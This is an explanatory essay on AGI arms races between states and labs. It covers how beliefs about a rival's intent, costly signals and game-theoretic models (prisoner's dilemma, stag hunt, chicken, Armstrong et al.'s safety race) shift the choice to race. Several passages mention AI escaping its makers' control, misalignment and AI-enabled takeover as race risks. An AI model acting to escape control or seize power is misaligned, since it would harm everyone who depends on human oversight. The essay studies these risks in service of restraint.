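# How Beliefs About a Rival's Commitment to AGI Speed Up or Slow Down an Arms Race

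## What it means for a rival to be committed to AGI, and why beliefs about it matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Several companies say they are trying to build it, and governments are deciding how much to help, hurry or restrain them. How fast each of these actors should move depends partly on what the others intend. A government has a reason to hurry, perhaps even to skimp on safety work, if its rival means to reach AGI soon and almost regardless of the consequences. If the rival mostly wants better factories and chatbots, the government can take its time.

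Governments and companies can't observe each other's intentions, so they guess at them from speeches, budgets, hiring and construction. When they act on those guesses, they give their rivals something new to interpret. A wrong guess can do as much harm as a right one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack first if it feared AI was about to let its rival carry out a disarming nuclear strike, even if AI could never make such a strike possible.

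### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as a system that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI systems with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. In judging strategic risk, participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cared less about such tests than about whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change a military outcome.

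Forecasts vary even more. In the 2025 volume, Miles Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. The gap comes partly from disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from different definitions of AGI, which Kreps says affect such estimates in general.

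Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. It might follow AGI quickly, because AGI could itself do AI research. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why it matters which of the two a rival is pursuing. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case the first country to build it would not necessarily gain the most. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for others to catch up and it could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The first-mover advantage, or the extra benefit of arriving before a rival, is therefore far larger in some scenarios than in others. A government that wants AI in every workplace may not want to race to superintelligence.

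### Four things that "committed" can mean

People who call a rival committed to AGI may mean that it believes AGI is possible, that it wants AGI, that it is able to build AGI, or that it will take serious risks to get there first. A rival can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A ministry may believe AGI is possible but dread it. A laboratory may badly want AGI but lack the chips to build it. A third actor may have the chips, money and talent to race but no motive, because it regards AGI as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to treat superintelligence this way for now.

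Policymakers, laboratories and investors in the same country may also differ on AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate the newsletter staged in 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, treats three questions separately: whether Chinese policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories think it feasible, and whether investors are putting serious money into it.

In the strict sense, commitment is resolve, or how much an actor will spend or endanger to build AGI. The willingness to take risks matters most for an arms race. Resolve is not fixed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. Officials who would otherwise never run that risk might run it because of what they believe about a rival.

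### Declared and revealed ambition

An actor's declared ambition is what it says it intends in plans, speeches and company statements, while its revealed ambition is what can be inferred from its spending, hiring, computing power and projects.

Declarations about AGI can mislead because people boast. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks most people use "AGI" as a fundraising term. *What is AGI* adds that companies often lack a shared definition, so an executive's remark may only be a personal view. An actor that fears alarming its rivals has the opposite incentive, which is to play down its interest in AGI and talk about practical uses in places like hospitals and factories.

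Translation also introduces errors. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations of the usual Chinese term for AGI: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A plan to develop the last of these sounds like a plan to develop useful software. When a 2026 forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, interpreted the term as "artificial general intelligence", a commenter objected that the phrase implied only AI that works across several domains. The opposing argument was that a five-year plan commits state resources and usually affects the promotion of provincial chiefs, so its priorities matter under any translation.

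Actions are harder to fake than words, but they are often ambiguous. Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, since progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes programmes that mix commerce and security, drawing talent, data and chips from the open economy while developing military capabilities. Words and actions can also conflict. Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet by October 2026 his government had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it was not racing consistently.

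Leaders often assume that a rival thinks as they do. *Deterrence and Perception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, warns that what one side intends as punishment the other may see as a reward. With AGI, the likely mistake is that a government that thinks superintelligence would decide everything assumes its rival thinks so too, and reads the rival's ordinary industrial policy as a bid for superintelligence. Leaders also neglect the other side's circumstances. Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) finds that when another state unpleasantly surprises them, they usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than the situation it faced. A company that hoards chips, for example, may be planning a sprint to AGI, or it may expect an embargo.

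One way to learn a rival's intentions is to ask, as the United States asked Stalin soon after the Second World War and as British officials often discussed asking Hitler. Eavesdropping seems more promising. One historian whom Jervis cites thought that even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet would have relaxed if they had read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But a tsar who knew that London was reading his telegrams could have planted reassuring ones. Even a sincere answer holds only for the present, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

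### The security dilemma and two readings of a rival

Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

Leaders who overlook the security dilemma do not see that their own arms frighten others, so they take the others' reaction as proof of aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a nation planning an attack had cause to fear the NATO treaty, and a senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty would show that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

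Jervis set out two accounts of how such rivalries turn into wars, which the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarise. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and grows more hostile. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with small differences can reach war this way, so conciliation is the safer policy. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it, so firmness from the start is safer. Jervis observes that people who argue for one model against the other mostly disagree about what a particular state wants, not about theory.

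Visible facts may do little to settle whether a rival is committed to AGI. Suppose a country builds four enormous data centres beside a dam, a year after its neighbour restricted chip exports to it. The centres train large AI models and run hospital software, and soldiers guard the gates. One of the neighbour's analysts takes the spiral reading. She thinks the country is afraid of being cut off, since the timing fits, and that anyone would guard such expensive machines. She advises easing the export rules and offering talks. Her colleague takes the deterrence reading. He sees more computing power than hospitals need, under military guard, in a country that mild restrictions did not deter, and he advises tighter rules and a larger programme at home. If the neighbour follows his advice and the country then adds a fifth data centre, both analysts will feel that events have proved them right.

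Rising hostility is therefore poor evidence for the spiral model. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, but Jervis judges that the escalation mostly revealed aims that really were incompatible, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. Two sides can be caught in a security dilemma even when they judge each other correctly, and another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception.

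The course notes also list conditions under which firmness works better. One is that the rival is an aggressor and knows it. Another is that the thing at stake is cumulative, so whoever gains some of it can then take more. Computing power and research talent may well be cumulative in this way, which is a serious argument for the deterrence reading.

### When beliefs decide the choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of a race. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both are worse off when both race than when neither does. If the game is played only once, beliefs about the rival don't affect either side's choice, since a side will race even if it fully trusts the other not to.

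In a coordination game, each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the other. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters all prefer stag to rabbit, but they catch the stag only if everyone stays at his post, so a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one first. If he voices his suspicion, the others begin to doubt him as well, which can help make the suspicion true.

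Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence could bring war, loss of control over the system, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. A state that expected its rival to hold back would then have no reason to go ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and add that restraint by one side makes the other substantially less likely to race. These arguments depend on how heavily a government weighs those dangers. A government that is confident it can control the technology, and expects the winner to gain dominance, faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race even against a rival it trusts.

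Officials can also miss the cooperative outcome because they leave it out of the options they compare. A British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis remarks that it did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

Where expectations matter, each side wants to know how far it can trust the other's assurances. Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere actor can make as easily as a sincere one. A public promise not to race is close to cheap talk. It puts some reputation at risk, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival. A costly signal is an act that shows an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would be unwilling to do it. Selling scarce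 chips to the rival might count, since a government determined to win would want to keep them.

Leaders can overlook or misread a rival's costly signals. American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's signing of the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw a threatening motive even in Khrushchev's cuts to the Soviet armed forces. Jervis explains that cooperative acts can seem like non-events, while crises and new weapons attract attention.

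### Two opposite errors

A government or company can race a rival that is not racing, or it can trust a rival that is.

Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, once argued that if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, an arms build-up would only have wasted money. That overlooks the security dilemma, in which a build-up may lead a peaceful rival to arm. A needless AI race would also leave less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Rendall and colleagues expect it to increase secrecy as well, and to make joint safety research between the United States and China much harder. They fear that if people come to believe a race is under way, China could feel compelled to start racing even if it wasn't before. The original mistake would then be very hard to discover, because China's response would seem to confirm the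 belief.

The standard example of misplaced trust is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders believed that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance of forces favoured them. A country that wrongly trusted a rival not to pursue superintelligence might discover its mistake too late to recover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to stay well ahead, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call that fear reasonable.

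An actor fears misplaced trust in a rival more if it thinks falling behind would be dangerous. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first.

Jervis judges that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. This is a reason to doubt a first suspicion, but it cannot settle any particular case, and a government that thinks misplaced trust is a much worse error may reasonably accept many false alarms. Even with hindsight, historians still disagree about whether Britain read Germany correctly before 1914. Jervis advised choosing policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about a rival proved wrong. Such policies would be firm enough not to embolden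 an aggressor and reassuring enough not to frighten a state that only wants to be safe. He admitted in 1988 that neither statesmen nor scholars had fully worked out how to do both.

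## How the expectation that a rival will race changes the choice to race

In a coordination game, a government races only if it expects its rival to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses a simple model to determine how strong that expectation has to be. In the model, two countries each make one choice.

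### The two-country game

Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace, which is faster but gives less priority to limiting risks. They choose at the same moment and can't see each other's choice. Exactly one of them then builds AGI, which here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Four numbers determine how each country fares:

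- A is the value of building AGI first.
- B is the value to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It stands for dangers such as loss of control over the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still wins against an accelerating one. It is less than one half.

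If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is cautious** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the gain from accelerating, called the edge here, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). But accelerating also brings the cost c, which the country would have avoided by staying cautious. Accelerating is the better choice only if the edge is larger than c.

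Now suppose the rival accelerates. If the country accelerates too, its chance of winning rises from x to 0.5, which gives it the same edge as before. It incurs no additional loss, because the rival's acceleration has already imposed c on both countries, so accelerating is always the better choice.

If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable but both countries prefer mutual caution.

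### How sure a government has to be

Abraham and colleagues do not attach a probability to the rival's choice, but it is easy to extend their payoffs in that way. Let q be the chance, in one government's judgement, that its rival will accelerate. Accelerating earns the edge in either case. It costs an additional c only if the rival would have been cautious, which has a chance of 1 − q. So accelerating pays when the edge exceeds (1 − q)c, or in other words when

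q > 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the edge is 0.2 × 80 = 16. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much depends on the size of the shared cost.

| Shared cost c | Both cautious | Country accelerates alone | Country is cautious alone | Both accelerate | Accelerating pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 20 | 0.6 |
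| 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | any value |

At c = 40, a government that thinks its rival is 55% likely to race expects a payoff of 29.2 from caution and 27.2 from accelerating, so it holds back. If a new intelligence report raises its estimate to 65%, while the technology and the danger stay the same, it expects 23.6 from caution and 25.6 from accelerating, so it races.

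At c = 20 the same government would have been racing all along, and it would stop only if its estimate fell below 20%. At c = 10 it races even if it is certain that the rival will hold back, so better intelligence about the rival would not change its decision. Only a change in the payoffs or the odds could.

The arithmetic assumes that both governments see the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also assume this and list it as a limitation of their model. Suppose one government puts the shared cost at 40 and the other at 10. The second will race regardless. If the first knows this, it will race too, even though it considers the race a terrible mistake. It will also race if it thinks there is only a 65% chance that the other puts the cost at 10. Two governments that both put the cost at 40 can therefore end up racing because each suspects the other of putting it at 10. This is why Abraham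 and colleagues look for ways to make the danger common knowledge, so that each side knows the other sees it too.

### Whether a second racer adds danger

The threshold stays below 1 however large c is; at c = 1,600, for example, it is 0.99. So a government that is certain its rival will race also joins the race, even if it expects the race to end in disaster. This result depends on the assumption that once one country is accelerating, a second adds no danger.

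There are good reasons to doubt that. A country under pressure from a competitor has less time for safety work than one racing alone, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If the second racer adds 8 to a shared loss of 40, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If it adds 16 or more, racing is never the better choice, even against a rival who is certain to race.

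The added danger can reverse the effect of the belief. Let c be 10 again, so that racing alone is attractive, but let a second racer add 20. Accelerating is now worthwhile only if q is *below* 0.6. Each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, which game theorists call chicken. A reputation for being determined to reach AGI would then scare competitors off, rather than draw them in as it would in the coordination game, so a country would have a reason to exaggerate its ambitions.

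In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. A government that accepted her argument would consider the shared cost, c, to be low, perhaps even negative, in which case both countries would be better off if both accelerated. Abraham and colleagues regard a negative c as implausible.

### When AGI seems near

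Governments can change their pace over time. In a second version of the game, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country collects an interim payoff from ordinary AI progress.

Suppose first that each country picks a pace and sticks to it. Let m be the amount by which a cautious country's interim payoff exceeds what it would get by accelerating alone. Mutual caution is stable if

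(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < m × p/(1 − p).

With c = 10, the left-hand side is 6. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, an m of about 0.3 is enough to keep both countries cautious, but if the chance is 50%, m has to be more than 6. News that AGI is close can therefore start a race even if neither country has changed its opinion of the other.

The belief that AGI is near can also slow a country down. With c = 40, fear of the shared cost favours caution, while interim profits tempt a country to accelerate. A country that would earn 3 more per round by accelerating will stay cautious only if the chance of AGI in each round is above one in nine, so it accelerates while AGI seems remote and slows down when AGI seems near. Much therefore depends on whether caution is more profitable before AGI arrives, which Abraham and colleagues leave open. A country that accelerates might suffer more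 accidents, but it might also sell better products.

Countries can also respond to what the other did earlier. Under the grim trigger rule, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. With no interim payoffs and c = 10, a value that made racing irresistible in the one-shot game, this threat keeps both countries cautious as long as the chance of AGI in a round is below 62.5%. A country that breaks the rule gains its edge of 16 only if AGI arrives before the other side reacts, but it is certain to lose 10.

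A "round" in this calculation is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If AGI might well arrive within that time, or if nobody can detect a breach at all, the threat of a response does not deter. It also fails in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma when both sides know which round is the last. Neither would hold back in the final round, so neither has anything to lose by accelerating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

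### How much the winner gains

The gap between A and B matters as much as the danger. Katzke and Futerman consider the case where that gap is largest. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because the argument for racing needs that premise. But they argue that a technology able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control, and that its power would also create the other dangers they fear, war and a takeover at home.

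In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With those numbers, racing is the better choice only for a state that is at least 89% sure its rival is racing. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, as long as they made cheating seem unlikely enough.

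Katzke and Futerman see political will as a bigger obstacle than inspection methods. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, which is one explanation for why arms control treaties are rare. But they expect this to be a smaller problem with a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train models with much less computing power.

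The 89% threshold depends heavily on the 10, which is a judgement about how bad a race would be. The threshold is much lower in another example from Katzke and Futerman, in which the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of keeping control. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead, preferring a 10% risk to a 20% one. It would stop only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%. In this example the United States can end the contest by building superintelligence, whereas in the payoffs above both states are still deciding whether to start.

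In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the premise that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A lead large enough to matter would be hard to build and keep, because returns to extra computing power and data diminish, and followers can copy a leader's model by training on its outputs or steal it outright. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies in 2025 were thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A country falling badly behind could also resort to sabotage.

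The usual argument for why a small lead matters is that AI could start improving itself so quickly that the lead would become huge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also make it likelier that nobody stayed in control, and then no country would have won. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since better security, perhaps with the help of AI, might protect a lead.

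In the RAND game, their doubts amount to a higher B. If the runner-up gets 60 instead of 20, the edge falls from 16 to 8. At c = 10, racing was worthwhile whatever a player believed, but now it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.2. This also loosens the assumption that there is a single winner, because a runner-up that can build its own AGI soon afterwards loses much less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 because of their doubts about domination. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, so a country should still race if there is any chance that its rival will. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact figures, but the case against racing needs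 a further step. They supply it by pointing out that cooperation has benefits of its own and makes the rival less likely to race. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 3.5, a country should race only if it thought the chance of its rival racing was more than one in three.

A more pessimistic RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), supports the view that danger makes restraint possible. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet each side does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time,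 such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Repeated play therefore doesn't reliably encourage restraint, since it can help in Abraham and colleagues' game but worsens the competition in Root's.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

The two countries in Abraham and colleagues' game are equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one country a lead and ask when pausing the development of superintelligence would be in each country's own interest. In their model, a country that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and one that pauses runs none. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. They measure the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 2 is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

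There are four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony both countries pause, in Preemption both race, and in Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races. Trust is a coordination game in which it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, and the countries' expectations of each other determine which happens.

Putting numbers into the formulas shows where each outcome occurs. The figures here assume that the winner takes everything and that chance plays only a small part in who wins. If the two countries are level, both race when the cost of losing control is below about 1.6, and both pause when it is above about 8.9. Between those values they are in Trust, so beliefs about the rival are decisive over a wide range. If one country has a lead that would let it win 88% of the time at equal pace, both race when the cost is below about 1.4 and both pause when it is above about 3.6. Between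 those values they are in Subversion. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it considers this worth the risk. The leader will probably win anyway and has more to fear from its own haste.

A leader in this position may be quite certain that the laggard is racing and still do better by pausing. In Abraham and colleagues' game, by contrast, certainty that the rival is racing always makes racing the better choice. The two models differ over where the danger comes from. In Abraham and colleagues' game it arises as soon as anyone accelerates, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it depends on how careful the winner was, so a leader that speeds up makes the world more dangerous.

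Expectations about the technology also affect the choice to race. Between equally matched rivals, the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers it by about the same amount. Governments that feel sure superintelligence is within reach are therefore more inclined to race for it.

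The weakest part of the model is its definition of pausing. A country that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. That sounds more like slow and careful development than a moratorium, and it makes pausing look better than it would be in practice. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how much geopolitical advantage any government would give up.

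### How a small suspicion can spread

So far q has been the chance that a rival *will* race, which may be much larger than the chance that it is determined to race whatever happens. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how even a tiny chance that a rival is determined to race can make q very large.

In one model of an arms race, two countries decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms suffers a large loss, and a country that arms alone makes a small gain. A country whose cost is lower than that gain will arm whatever the other does. A country with a higher cost would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if it expected its rival to.

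For example, suppose the loss is 100, the gain is 4, and a country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80. Only countries with a cost below 4 are determined to arm, so the chance of meeting one is 5%. But a 5% chance of losing 100 is enough to persuade a country with a cost of 8 to arm as a precaution. Including the countries that arm as a precaution, the chance that a rival will arm is 11%. That persuades countries with slightly higher costs to arm too, which raises the chance to 18%, then 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%. At the next step, every country arms. The two governments go through this reasoning before either has bought a weapon, and there is a 90% chance that neither was determined to arm.

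The spread does not always reach every country. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it does if, for every possible cost of arming, the chance that a rival's cost is no higher, multiplied by the loss, is at least as large as the cost itself. If countries with low costs are rare enough, the spread stops early and most countries stay unarmed. It also can't start if either country's preferences are common knowledge, so transparency by one side may be enough to stop it.

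Baliga and Sjöström find a way for non-binding talk between two governments to work, even though each wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. They divide countries into three types. Very tough countries always arm, normal countries arm only if they are almost sure that the other side will, and fairly tough countries mainly want to do whatever the other side does. Before choosing whether to arm, each country sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message.

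Fairly tough countries send the aggressive message, while normal and very tough countries send the conciliatory one. The aggressive message often leads to an arms race, but it removes all doubt about what the other side will do. If both countries send it, each learns that the other is not very tough, and neither arms. If only one sends it, both arm. If both send the conciliatory message, normal countries stay unarmed and very tough ones arm. A normal country therefore sometimes stays unarmed while its rival arms, but it will accept that risk if very tough countries are rare, and the chance of an arms race then falls from certainty to almost zero.

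Baliga and Sjöström cite Ronald Reagan as a historical example of successful toughness, because he denounced the Soviet Union as an evil empire and later reached arms control agreements with it. Their example of betrayal is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it.

Such talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other will arm. Even in the favourable case it may fail, because the countries can ignore each other's messages. Baliga and Sjöström also treat each country as a single person with settled preferences, though they point out that real countries contain extremists who may dislike a relaxation of tension and try to frighten the other side's leaders. Roussel and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own model, which is that an American administration facing an election every four years may sacrifice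 the country's long-term interests. The difficulty is greater with AGI, because private companies do most of the building and have rivals of their own.

### Reassurance that costs something

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that a government can use costly signals to reassure a suspicious rival, as long as trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Both kinds of state lose equally if a rival takes advantage of them, but only the untrustworthy kind wants to take advantage of the rival, and it gives up that chance by cooperating.

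*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's game and tests it on people. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while a hostile player's payoffs for these are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if both refuse to cooperate and −1 if the other exploits it. If they played only once, a benign player would cooperate only if it thought its partner was more likely than not to be benign. A first round with smaller stakes gives the players a chance to learn each other's type. If those stakes are very small, hostile players cooperate too, so that they can cheat later when more is at stake. If they are very large, even benign players won't risk cooperating. In between, only benign players cooperate, so they can recognise each other. Kydd showed that this middle range exists however little the players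 trust each other at first.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The signals worked as Kydd had described. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

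But they cooperated much less often than Kydd's theory implies, and initial distrust did more harm than it implies. When the odds of a benign partner were one in three, pairs of benign players still ended in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even with moderate stakes and even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. The percentages may not carry over to heads of government, who have advisers and far more time to think than students playing for a dollar. The experiment is better evidence that reassurance can fail between well-meaning parties who know the rules and the odds exactly than of how often it would fail between governments.

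A government that wants to show it is not racing to AGI needs to find a step that it would accept but a racing government would refuse. A declaration of peaceful intent proves nothing, because a racing government could easily make one too. Stopping all advanced AI development might be so large a sacrifice that even a government with no wish to race would refuse. Letting foreign inspectors into one large data centre for a year might work, provided that a government bent on winning would lose too much by doing the same.

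## What happens when rivals can see each other's progress

An inspector sent to confirm that a country is not racing to AGI will probably also learn how much progress the country has made. Rivals could find that information reassuring or alarming, and researchers who model technology races disagree about which is more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that the more competitors know about one another's capabilities, the more dangerous their race becomes. Later models suggest that such knowledge can calm a race, and that rivals may be unable to hold back without it. The effect depends largely on what rivals see and whether they still have time to respond.

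### Knowing who is ahead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.7 scores 0.5. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.4, whose AI then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

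When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking. The other important number is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how careful the teams will be under three conditions. With two teams, the chance of disaster is as follows:

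- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, it is 1 − µ/(2e), falling to zero once µ reaches 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it is 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) when µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) when µ is higher.
- If each team knows both capabilities, it is 1 − µ/(3e) when µ is below e, and e/µ − e²/(3µ²) when µ is higher.

| µ | Enmity | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
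|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Cutting corners helps such a team only if the race is close, but it makes the team's AI more dangerous in every case where it would have won anyway.

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The stronger team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak.

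When both capabilities are known, the leader bases its safety level on the gap between them, because the other team may cut corners to overtake it. If e = 1 and the gap is 0.1, a leader with a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a rival that went just below 0.4. The rival would do that, since a 40% chance of success is better than losing. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.1, where the rival would have to give up all its precautions to catch up. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1.

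Suppose µ = 1.5, e = 1 and the teams' capabilities are 1.4 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 90%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.2 instead of 1.3, knowing both capabilities removes the danger, because the leader can be completely safe and still win.

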